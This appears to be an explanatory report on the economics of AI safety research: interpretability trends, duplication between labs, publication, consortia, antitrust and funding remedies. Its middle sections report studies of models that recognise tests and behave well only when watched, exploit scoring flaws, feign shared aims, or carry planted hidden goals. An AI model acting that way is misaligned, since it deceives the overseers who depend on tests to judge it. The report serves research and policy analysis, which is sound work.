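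The Google DeepMind team gave autoencoders lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in them. By December 2025 the team had also stopped trying to explain completely how a network works (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). Instead, it chose specific safety problems, tried the simplest method first and measured success on a practical task. The team thought it would have progressed much faster in 2024 if it had used such tasks instead of reconstruction scores.

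Disappointing results and departing researchers are both signs that easy gains are running out, but autoencoders could still be improved. Smith and colleagues pointed to Matryoshka autoencoders, a fairly small change to the training method that made substantial progress on two known faults. Nobody seems to have counted how many people left autoencoder research, so we can't check whether those who stayed became more productive. Some of those who left probably moved to neighbouring problems. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability, the approach that Google DeepMind adopted.

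### The return to neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., January 2026) reported that explaining a language model's computations in terms of neurons requires no more neurons than the number of autoencoder features otherwise needed. Researchers can therefore use neurons without first training an autoencoder.

In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went further. Its author, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread the original evidence against using neurons as the unit of analysis, some of which Cammarata had helped produce. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, which counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, about 90% of neurons had one main function and about 7% had two related ones. Neurons that seemed to mix functions had often developed them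 in connected steps. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then also "do it yourself".

Anthropic published similar findings in November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

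A shortage of easy results is the least likely explanation for this history, because researchers found new results in the neurons they had set aside. Cammarata's work on image models suggests that the earlier method was wrong. Much of the case against studying neurons had come from InceptionV1, an early image model. When Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements to its architecture but no extra size or data, nearly every neuron in its last layer became easy to interpret. Someone could probably have run this experiment years earlier.

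The results on language models look more like a new pool of easy results. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. By 2026, both the models and the tools had changed. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used AI agents to run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given such a description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage when the alternative was random text. It isn't clear how many of these results researchers could have reached in 2023.

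It is also too early to say that studying neurons is the right method. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job rather than two. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons a model needs for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep its predictions almost unchanged. The number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. Even if each neuron is readable, a complete explanation of a large model would still be enormous.

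Readable descriptions can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Practical tests have had mixed results so far. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons could steer a model about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. But neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text, much as autoencoder features had in Google DeepMind's test. Neurons do have the advantage of needing no extra training.

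### Training methods and demonstrations of misalignment

The closest thing to a benchmark history for methods that train a model to behave better, such as feedback training, covers about two days. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to correct ten known faults in small models, including deception, flattery and cheating. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a model with it and received a score.

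The best scores rose steadily for all ten faults, which suggests that the easy fixes hadn't run out. If about 150 proposals for one fault had been independent draws from the same distribution, as in Kortum's simplest case, about 5.6 would have set a new record, half of them in the first ten attempts. Counting the actual records would show whether the agents did better than this by learning from earlier attempts.

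Experienced researchers also proposed fixes for seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' result is the best of many noisy scores.

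Anthropic reported that in another experiment, nine AI agents tried to train a model without correct labels to perform as well as one trained with them. They closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. That leaves other teams little room to improve the score on this benchmark, but the problem of supervising AI systems on questions people can't answer is much larger than the benchmark covers.

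Demonstrations of misalignment were rare in the labs' publications up to 2024 and have multiplied since, but nobody seems to have measured the effort behind them. The best evidence on whether easy results are running out comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on this model, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When researchers altered its internal activity to weaken that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%, as Nanda and colleagues recount.

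Finding misbehaviour took more work than it had in earlier models because the model had changed in a way that made the old tests unreliable. Although the extra work would normally suggest fishing out, researchers hadn't used up the easy demonstrations, and the same change gave them a new behaviour to study.

### What refills a pool

New models make more easy results available when they do things that earlier models didn't. Nanda and colleagues mention models that exploit flaws in their scoring, recognise tests or pretend to share their developers' aims. New tools also help. For example, researchers can train an open model on invented documents to plant hidden goals like the ones that auditing teams practise finding.

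AI systems that do research could also find results that people have missed. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments and learn from them. Each model worked on eight research problems by telling a fixed coding agent what to run on a single chip. At least two human experts worked on each problem under the same conditions.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem (with a wide 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37), so it could reach the same score in less than half the computing time. An average run also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, but their final scores have still doubled only about every 15 months.

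Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems in advance, and models seem to be worse at deciding what to study. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between two safety research proposals at a time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar pattern in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published, but they mostly failed to pick better questions.

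If the same is true of safety research, AI will use up known problems faster than it finds new ones. If AI raised the discovery rate for each result in the earlier pool of 20 from 0.5 to 1.15 a year, the field would find 13.7 results in the first year instead of 7.9, but only 4.3 in the second instead of 4.8. This assumes that the full 2.3-fold gain carries over.

Refilling the pool only partly changes this. If new models bring four more results within reach every year, the field will eventually find four a year at either speed, because it can't keep finding results faster than they become available. Faster research still helps, since researchers would find the average result about 10 months after it came within reach instead of 24.

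### Cheaper research and duplication

Lower costs also attract more teams to the same problem. In the earlier example, where the winner keeps 10% of a $1 billion result, four teams join when each team costs $20 million, although three would be best. If AI halves the cost, nine teams join, although four would be best. Total spending rises from $80 million to $90 million, and the number of unnecessary teams rises from one to five.

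The extra teams may also have similar ideas, especially if they all use the same AI model. Chen and colleagues' agents could build on one another's work because they saw each other's methods and scores on a shared forum, which rival labs don't have. Even so, the variety of the agents' ideas stayed roughly flat, declining slightly, as their scores rose. When Chen and colleagues told other agents to reject ideas that weren't novel enough, the winning method for reducing flattery scored 64 for novelty instead of 39, while the human ideas scored 36. A lab can therefore ask its agents for variety, but it has little reason to if the familiar idea scores well.

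Easy results should run out fastest, and labs should duplicate each other's work most, where a computer can score the work. *Alignment is not solved* suggests that automated audits can measure the alignment of models already in use, and that automated attacks can measure progress on control. Theory and decisions about which failures to worry about are harder to score, so human researchers may remain scarce in those areas even when AI research is cheap.

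### How much credit an easy result deserves

If one team doesn't find an easy result, another usually will soon. Suppose three teams work on an easy problem that would take any one of them six months on average, and three others work on a hard problem that would take any one of them ten years on average. By the race model's formula, losing one team from each group delays the easy result by one month and the hard one by 20 months.

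The difference in value is larger if the hard result makes a new field of research possible. Suppose that further work is worth $200 million, while the easy result is worth $10 million. At a discount rate of 5%, having the hard result 20 months sooner is worth about $16 million, and having the easy one a month sooner is worth about $42,000. AI makes the contribution from an easy result even smaller. A researcher who publishes a fix for a well-measured fault deserves little credit for the fix itself if AI agents would have found a better one the same day.

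But it is hard to know who opened a field. Cammarata's essay may have done more than anything else to revive discussion of neurons, yet Arora and colleagues had published one of the central findings nine months earlier, and inneratom-ai credits still earlier work by the research group Transluce, from November 2025. Without the essay, the evidence would probably have appeared at about the same time, although fewer people might have noticed it. Opening a field can also do harm if the method is poor. If Google DeepMind's team was right that the field over-invested in autoencoders, their early success drew in people who could have done more elsewhere.

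One objection to this way of giving credit is that results look easy only afterwards. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic called the disappointing outcome "entirely foreseeable". The critic had left interpretability out of an earlier list of research problems, so the doubt wasn't invented later. Another commenter argued that nobody can predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have either. Smith and colleagues, who had worked on autoencoders, found it extremely hard to tell a fixable fault from a fundamental one.

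A funder can reduce this bias by asking researchers, before a project starts, how likely they think it is to succeed and whether anyone else would try it. The answers may differ a great deal. The best method Anthropic found for weakening Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests needed only one pair of contrasting prompts, and it outperformed methods based on autoencoders. Anyone with access to the model could have copied it quickly, but how soon a rival would have found it also depends on whether they would have thought to try something so simple.

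## Publishing, joint research and outside funding as remedies

Labs would repeat less of each other's work if they knew what their rivals had tried, and outside money can pay for work on problems that no lab has a reason to study. But sharing a result can reduce the reward for finding it, and a grant can replace money that a lab would have spent anyway. The table lists the main benefit and the main risk of five remedies.

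| Remedy | Failure it treats | Failure it can worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing | Rivals keep working on a solved problem | Too little research, if the finder keeps less of the value |
| Joint research | Several labs pay for the same work | Too few different approaches |
| Grants | Nobody works on problems with a low capture share | Labs cut their own spending |
| Prizes | Nobody works on problems with a low capture share | Too many teams, if the prize is large |
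| Compulsory insurance | Labs ignore harm to outsiders | Carelessness and secrecy, if insurers can't observe the risk |

### Earlier publication of patents

Suppose three teams each have a discovery rate of 0.25 a year, and one finds a method that stops models from cheating. If it keeps the method secret, the other two will each need another four years on average to find it, a total of eight team-years of duplicated work. Publishing the method would let them stop searching the same day.

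A change in American patent law gives some evidence that earlier disclosure reduces duplication. Before late 2000, the US patent office kept applications secret until it granted the patent. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 then required it to publish most new applications 18 months after filing, as European offices already did. In *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* (2020), Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues measured duplication by identifying applications that were blocked because an earlier one already described the invention. They found that the law reduced duplication in both the American and the European patent systems.

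Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, compared American patents with European patents on the same inventions. The law didn't affect the European patents, but it brought publication of the American ones forward by about two years. American patents then received more citations, and received them sooner. Very similar patents overlapped less and distantly related ones overlapped more, so inventors seem to have avoided one another's exact inventions while borrowing more of one another's ideas. They also abandoned fewer applications.

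Early publication did not reduce research spending. The law led to more disclosure in fields where patents had taken longer to grant, and firms in those fields raised their research spending by about 4% for each standard deviation of extra delay.

These inventors gave up secrecy but could still get a patent. A lab that publishes a safety method usually lets everyone use it for free, so it may lose more than they did. In the earlier example of a $1 billion result, four teams join when the winner keeps 10% of the value, but none would join if publishing cut that share to 2%. The effect depends on how the lab benefits from the method. Publishing gives competitors part of the benefit if the method mainly improves the lab's product, but a lab that mainly gains reputation has to publish to get it.

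### News of a rival's failure

Publishing failures can prevent duplication too. When a company drops a drug during clinical trials, its competitors usually find out. They then have one less rival, which is a reason to continue, but the failure is also a sign that their own drug may not work.

*Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) found that when a competitor's drug fails, what companies learn about their own projects affects their decisions more than the reduced competition does. They reacted most when the failed drug was for the same disease and used the same technology as their own, becoming more than twice as likely to end their project.

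The earlier example of a shared approach shows why similarity between teams' approaches matters. Each team starts with a 30% chance of success. If one team fails, the chance that the shared approach is sound falls from 50% to 29%, and the next team's chance of success falls to 17%. A team with an unrelated approach still has a 30% chance.

News of a failure can also lead other teams to quit too early. In the example, the approach could still be sound after one team has failed, but nobody will find out if everyone else quits. A report that explains why the attempt failed is more useful than an announcement that it did. Google DeepMind's researchers, for example, reported their disappointing results with sparse autoencoders in enough detail for others to judge whether the problem applied to their own work.

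### Why labs withhold safety research

*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post by a participant in the research training programme MATS, collects accounts of what labs publish and suggests why they withhold the rest. The accounts come mostly from current and former employees, some anonymous.

Accounts differ on how much of its safety research OpenAI publishes. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that the company didn't publish most of its safety work. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said that it published most of its research relevant to existential risk. Both may be right, because French-Owen saw more work on practical risks, such as hate speech and self-harm, than on theoretical ones. Steven Adler, another former employee, met resistance on several projects that drew attention to existential risk. Gao did not, but warned that colleagues' experiences might differ.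 A former policy researcher said it was much harder to publish work that raised a problem without offering a solution.

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially cautious about papers that could help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than competitors' models.

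Two Anthropic researchers gave the post's author similar accounts, one in late 2023 and one in 2025. The first said the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. The second said researchers were generally free to publish, but teams weighed a paper's value against the work of writing it.

The post's list of commercial motives is more speculative. Its author suggests that a lab might withhold a safety method for several reasons:

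- It wants customers to see it as the only safe lab.
- The method makes its products more useful.
- It expects stricter rules and wants to be the first to comply.
- The method is too expensive to use, and critics would ask why the lab wasn't using it.

The author thinks most unpublished work probably stays unpublished for more ordinary reasons, such as lack of time or results too small to be worth a paper. Some secrecy also protects the public, because a description of how to get past a model's safeguards could help an attacker.

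The right remedy depends on why labs don't publish. Short research notes would help if the main obstacle is the work of writing papers, but they wouldn't persuade a lab that sees its methods as a competitive advantage. There is better evidence of that attitude in the self-driving car industry. The post cites an April 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues in which people who worked on self-driving cars said safety knowledge gave their companies an edge.

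Even a temporary delay in publishing can cause some duplication. If two rival teams each have a discovery rate of 0.25 per year, there is a 22% chance that at least one of them will find the same result during a six-month embargo. Secrecy also makes it harder for outside researchers to choose problems. They may repeat work a lab has already done, or leave an obvious problem alone because they wrongly assume a lab is working on it.

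One possible advantage of secrecy is that a lab unable to copy a rival's method has to build its own safety team, which may then understand the method better and apply it more carefully. Cohen and Levinthal similarly argue that firms need to do their own research to learn from others.

### When a safety warning speeds up a rival

A lab may have to reveal something about its own progress to warn others of a danger. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The warning helped software companies fix the vulnerabilities, but rivals also learned from it that Anthropic had a model able to find them.

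Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models this problem with two labs. One has proof that its model has a dangerous ability and decides whether to publish a warning. A warning leads others to strengthen their defences. The rival can't tell from the warning how advanced the first lab is, but it knows that advanced labs find such dangers more often. It then decides whether to speed up its own research. The rival gains more from speeding up if the first lab is ahead but still within reach.

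An advanced lab has more to lose from a faster rival, so it stays silent about dangers more often. The rival takes this into account and treats a warning as weaker evidence of progress than it would if labs had to report every danger.

Suppose that 60% of labs with such proof are advanced, and that the rival gains from speeding up only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the lab is advanced. A faster rival costs an advanced lab $6 million and a less advanced one $2 million. Preparing the warning costs from zero to $20 million. The table applies Ding's formulas to these made-up figures for two levels of a lab's reward for warning, which includes its own safety and any subsidy.

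| | Reward of $7 million | Reward of $10.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an advanced lab warns | 20% | 30% |
| Chance that a less advanced lab warns | 30% | 45% |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | 50% | 75% |
| Chance that a dangerous finding leads to a warning and a faster rival | 12% | 27% |

Raising the reward by 50% produces 50% more warnings, but more than doubles the chance that a dangerous finding makes the rival speed up. An outsider examining the warnings would see no sign of this, because half of them come from advanced labs at both reward levels.

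If a lab gives warnings only to avoid an accident that would also hurt it, its warnings make an accident less likely, because it warns only when the better defences outweigh the danger from a faster rival. A subsidy removes this guarantee, since the lab might then warn for the money. In Ding's model, the subsidy that minimises accidents is above zero only if the lab has little to lose from an accident, and even then that subsidy has an upper limit. Adding a confidential channel for some reports can make rivals less likely to speed up after each public warning.

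No one has measured this effect at real labs. Ding notes that public records can't show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. OpenAI did report starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. A rumour may cause more duplication than a published paper, because rivals learn that a result is within reach without getting the result itself.

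Ding's model concerns warnings about dangers, and the balance may differ for safety methods. A published method can also help rivals make their own systems safer, though Gan's model suggests they might respond by going faster.

### Joint research and the Sematech consortium

Labs can also avoid duplication by doing research together. Cooperation between competitors can break antitrust law, which forbids companies from agreeing to limit competition, so in 1984 the United States passed the National Cooperative Research Act to make joint research less legally risky. Under the Act, a court must weigh a research venture's benefits against its harm to competition and can't treat it as automatically illegal. Partners that notify the government of their venture and later lose an antitrust case over it generally pay only the actual damages instead of three times that amount.

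The protection doesn't cover agreements about prices or sales, and it generally doesn't let the partners restrict the research each does separately. Congress extended it to joint production in 1993 and to standards organisations in 2004, but the 2004 change doesn't protect the companies that take part in setting a standard.

The best-known American consortium from this period is Sematech. Fourteen chip makers founded it in 1987 to improve manufacturing methods, and the government contributed about $100 million a year. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-Tech R&D Subsidies*, considered two ways it might have affected its members' total research spending. Spending should have risen if Sematech committed members to research that each would otherwise have left to the others, but could have fallen if it let them share work that each would otherwise have done separately.

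Irwin and Klenow estimated that Sematech's members spent about $300 million less on research than they would have otherwise. This suggests that the consortium reduced duplication more than it corrected underspending. It also weakens the case for the government's contribution, since companies that were saving money through the consortium might have paid for it themselves.

The study measured spending but not how much the members learned, so it can't rule out that they cut back on useful research. The members also chose to join, so they may have differed from other chip makers in ways that affected their spending.

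As in Spence's model, labs that share their research can get the same knowledge for less money. But the saving helps safety only if the labs spend it on other safety problems rather than on capability research. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, cooperating firms do more research than competing firms only when more than half of each firm's knowledge leaks to the other.

A consortium can also reduce the number of approaches tried. If the three teams with unrelated approaches in the earlier example formed a consortium and pursued only one approach, they would save two teams' costs, but their chance of success would fall from 66% to 30%. Labs could keep most of the benefit of cooperation by sharing tools, data and negative results while still trying different methods.

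### What AI labs have agreed to share

Frontier labs have made several agreements since 2025, but most cover information about dangers or ways of testing and checking models. None clearly requires labs to share safety methods.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. In March 2025, all four signed an information-sharing agreement that the Forum had drafted. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, they agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capabilities. The public description of the agreement doesn't seem to include methods for dealing with these dangers, and it doesn't make clear how binding the agreement is.

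OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three had discussed a standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for labs to coordinate.

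Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes it as modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, but its enforcement powers are still unclear.

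Its founders also have to decide whether it should test models itself and how to divide the work with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already does some testing. 李 reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that some members of the working group doubt the centre has enough resources. Critics worry that the new body could become a barrier to competitors, particularly developers of open models, who might have little say in the standards.

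More companies signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to a one-page text that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. In December, the companies agreed to form internal monitoring teams, hire outside auditors and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by the end of the year. They also agreed that by the end of January 2027 they would have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to complete a review by an independent board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

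| Arrangement | What it covers | Does it cover research results? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances | Apparently not safety methods |
| Talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Coordination on safety, including common standards | Not as far as the companies have said |
| Planned standards body | Tests, incident reports and auditors | No sign of it in the reported plans |
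| White House accord | Internal teams, controls, audits and board reviews | Not in the published commitments |

These arrangements could still reduce duplication. If labs agree on a common test for a dangerous ability, they don't each need to design one. When one lab reports an incident, others can learn about the weakness without having a similar incident themselves. The roadmaps might also show which problems several labs plan to work on, but only if they are much more detailed than a list of goals.

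Each company's monitoring team and auditor will repeat some of the others' work, but much of this is useful. One lab's audit can't show whether another lab has applied a method properly, and for some dangers the outcome depends on the least careful lab. But common standards could make crowding worse if labs concentrate on the failures that auditors test for and neglect the rest.

### Does antitrust law prevent cooperation?

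AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so they could slow development together. According to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration thought the companies wanted to protect themselves from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, likewise called the request a ruse.

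A narrower bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data, according to Claims Journal. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that the bill's supporters had secured a place for a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. Schnabel and Crane (2026) argued in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* that a law was needed to keep uncertainty from discouraging legitimate cooperation on security.

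In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether competing labs would need special protection to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption but wanted the government to explain what the law allows, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Several suggested that labs could describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. One expert warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that harm competition. Another thought that any explicit coordination would need an exemption or guidance.

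The experts were asked about slowing down, which is legally harder to defend than joint research because an agreement to delay products directly limits competition. An agreement to study why models cheat might not, and the 1984 Act already protects many agreements of this kind. Miller also argues, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that existing law leaves labs more room for safety work than the debate suggests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company didn't need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

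Antitrust law is probably not the main reason labs duplicate safety research, because a lab can publish a method without an agreement with anyone. Legal uncertainty may matter more when labs want to share unpublished plans. Sharing plans would prevent more duplication than publishing finished results, but it could also reveal what products the labs are working on.

### Grants, prizes and compulsory insurance

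A grant pays researchers whether or not they succeed. It suits problems where nobody can describe the result in advance, and small groups that can't afford to work for years without income. However, the funder has to choose the team and bears the cost of failure.

A prize pays only for success, so the funder doesn't have to know which team is best. It increases the winner's reward, which directly addresses a low capture share. But a prize that is too large creates the same wasteful race as a valuable patent.

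In the earlier example, the result is worth $1 billion and each team costs $20 million. If the finder could keep none of that value, a prize of $70 million would attract three teams, which is the best number, while a prize of $300 million would attract 14. The expected payment for the $70 million prize would be about $66 million in today's money, compared with $60 million for grants to the same three teams.

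The prize has to be larger when the problem may have no solution. If the chance that a solution exists is only 20%, the prize has to be at least $120 million to attract even one team. The funder would probably never have to pay it, but the team would face an 80% chance of getting nothing. A frontier lab could afford that risk, but a small nonprofit probably couldn't.

A funder also has to define the result well enough to know when a team has earned the prize. This is easier when the result is a lower cheating rate on a secret set of tests than when it is a better theory of why models cheat. Prizes would therefore tend to go to problems where progress is easy to score, which are the ones labs and AI agents are already most likely to work on.

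Compulsory insurance can give a lab more reason to use safer methods and to pay for finding them. Suppose a lab worth $5 billion could cause $100 billion of damage. It can't lose more than its own value, so a method that lowers the yearly chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points saves it at most $5 million a year in expected losses. If the law required the lab to carry $20 billion of insurance, and the insurer based the premium on the risk, the same method would lower its premium by $20 million a year.

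In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when the benefit of insurance outweighs moral hazard, the tendency of insured companies to take less care because someone else pays for the damage. Insurers can inspect a company, charge it more for careless work or refuse to cover it. They have sometimes paid for safety research and spread safer methods. They have also sometimes underpriced policies to win customers, or encouraged companies to hide information that could be used against them in court.

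Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers, because those people can't punish the company by taking their business elsewhere. Trout therefore proposes requiring only a few large AI developers to insure, and only against catastrophic risks. Under the proposal, the law would encourage these developers to use one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. It would also ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they cover.

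A mutual insurer could reduce both underspending and duplication. Suppose a safety method would reduce each of three labs' insured losses by $20 million, or 2% of the method's total value. In the race example, one team gives each lab expected savings of about $17 million, so no lab would pay the $20 million that a team costs. A mutual that covered all three labs would count savings of about $50 million and fund one team. It wouldn't fund a second, which would add less than $5 million to the total savings. This is an inference from the race model. One team would be a large improvement on none, although three would still be best for the world.

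Unlike a funder of grants or prizes, an insurer needs to know how much a safety method reduces the chance of a catastrophe, and there have been too few AI catastrophes to learn from. If it guesses badly, labs may spend money on lowering their premiums rather than making their systems safer. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance firm that has an interest in such a requirement but didn't fund the research.

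### A funder's choice between a crowded topic and an empty one

Suppose a funder has $60 million, enough to pay for three teams, and the figures are the same as in the prize example. The funder can support a crowded topic, where the winner keeps 30% of the result's value, or an empty one, where the winner keeps nothing. The table also includes two topics in between.

The effect of the grant depends on how labs respond. A lab may withdraw its team if the team now has less chance of winning, which economists call crowding out. The fourth column assumes that labs withdraw teams until the remaining ones can expect to recover their costs. The last column assumes that labs don't respond. Values are in millions of dollars.

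| Share the winner keeps | Lab teams before the grant | Lab teams that leave | Value added if labs respond | Value added if labs don't respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 7% | 3 | 3 | 0 | 30 |
| 3% | 1 | 1 | 104 | 119 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 938 | 938 |

On the crowded topic, the grant is wasted whether or not labs respond to it. If they respond by cutting their own spending, the number of teams stays at 14 and the result arrives no sooner. The labs could spend the $60 million they save on capability research, which the funder may then have unintentionally paid for. On the empty topic, labs have no spending for the grant to replace.

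Three teams is the best number for the topic in the second row, so a grant would add less than it cost, even if every lab team stayed. This row is the easiest to get wrong because a funder who saw only three teams on an important problem might think it neglected.

Nobody has measured how labs change their safety spending when outsiders pay for similar work. The drug firms in Cockburn and Henderson's data barely responded to rivals' budgets, which supports the last column, but grants might affect AI labs differently. Labs may add their own money, as Google DeepMind did when it joined a fund for research on multi-agent safety. Before making a grant, a funder could ask a lab how much it plans to spend on the topic, though the lab would have a reason to understate its plans if it hoped the funder would pay instead.

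If several topics have no teams working on them, the funder should usually spread its money across them, because the first team on a topic adds far more than the second or third. Three teams on one topic add $938 million, while one team on each of three topics adds $2.5 billion.

A topic may also have no teams working on it because experts think it is hopeless. In the example, one team is worth funding if the problem has at least a 2.4% chance of being solvable. A second team is worth funding if the chance is at least 26%, and a third if it is at least 70%. Doubt about a neglected topic is therefore more often a reason to start with one team than to fund none. These thresholds depend on the example's $1 billion value, and funders can easily overestimate the importance of an unfamiliar problem.

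Good researchers may be scarcer than money, in which case the funder has to consider what its three teams would otherwise be doing. Hiring them away from the crowded topic would reduce the value of the work there by only about $4 million, even if the labs didn't replace them. Hiring the only team on another neglected topic would reduce the value of the work there by $833 million, as much as one team adds to the empty topic.

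The result also has to reach the labs that train the models. A lab that has never studied the problem may be unable to use the solution, and it has little reason to learn how if it gains nothing from doing so. On a topic with no capture share, a funder may therefore need to pay for more than the research. It could also pay the team to test its method on a lab's own models, or support a researcher inside the lab who can put the method to use.
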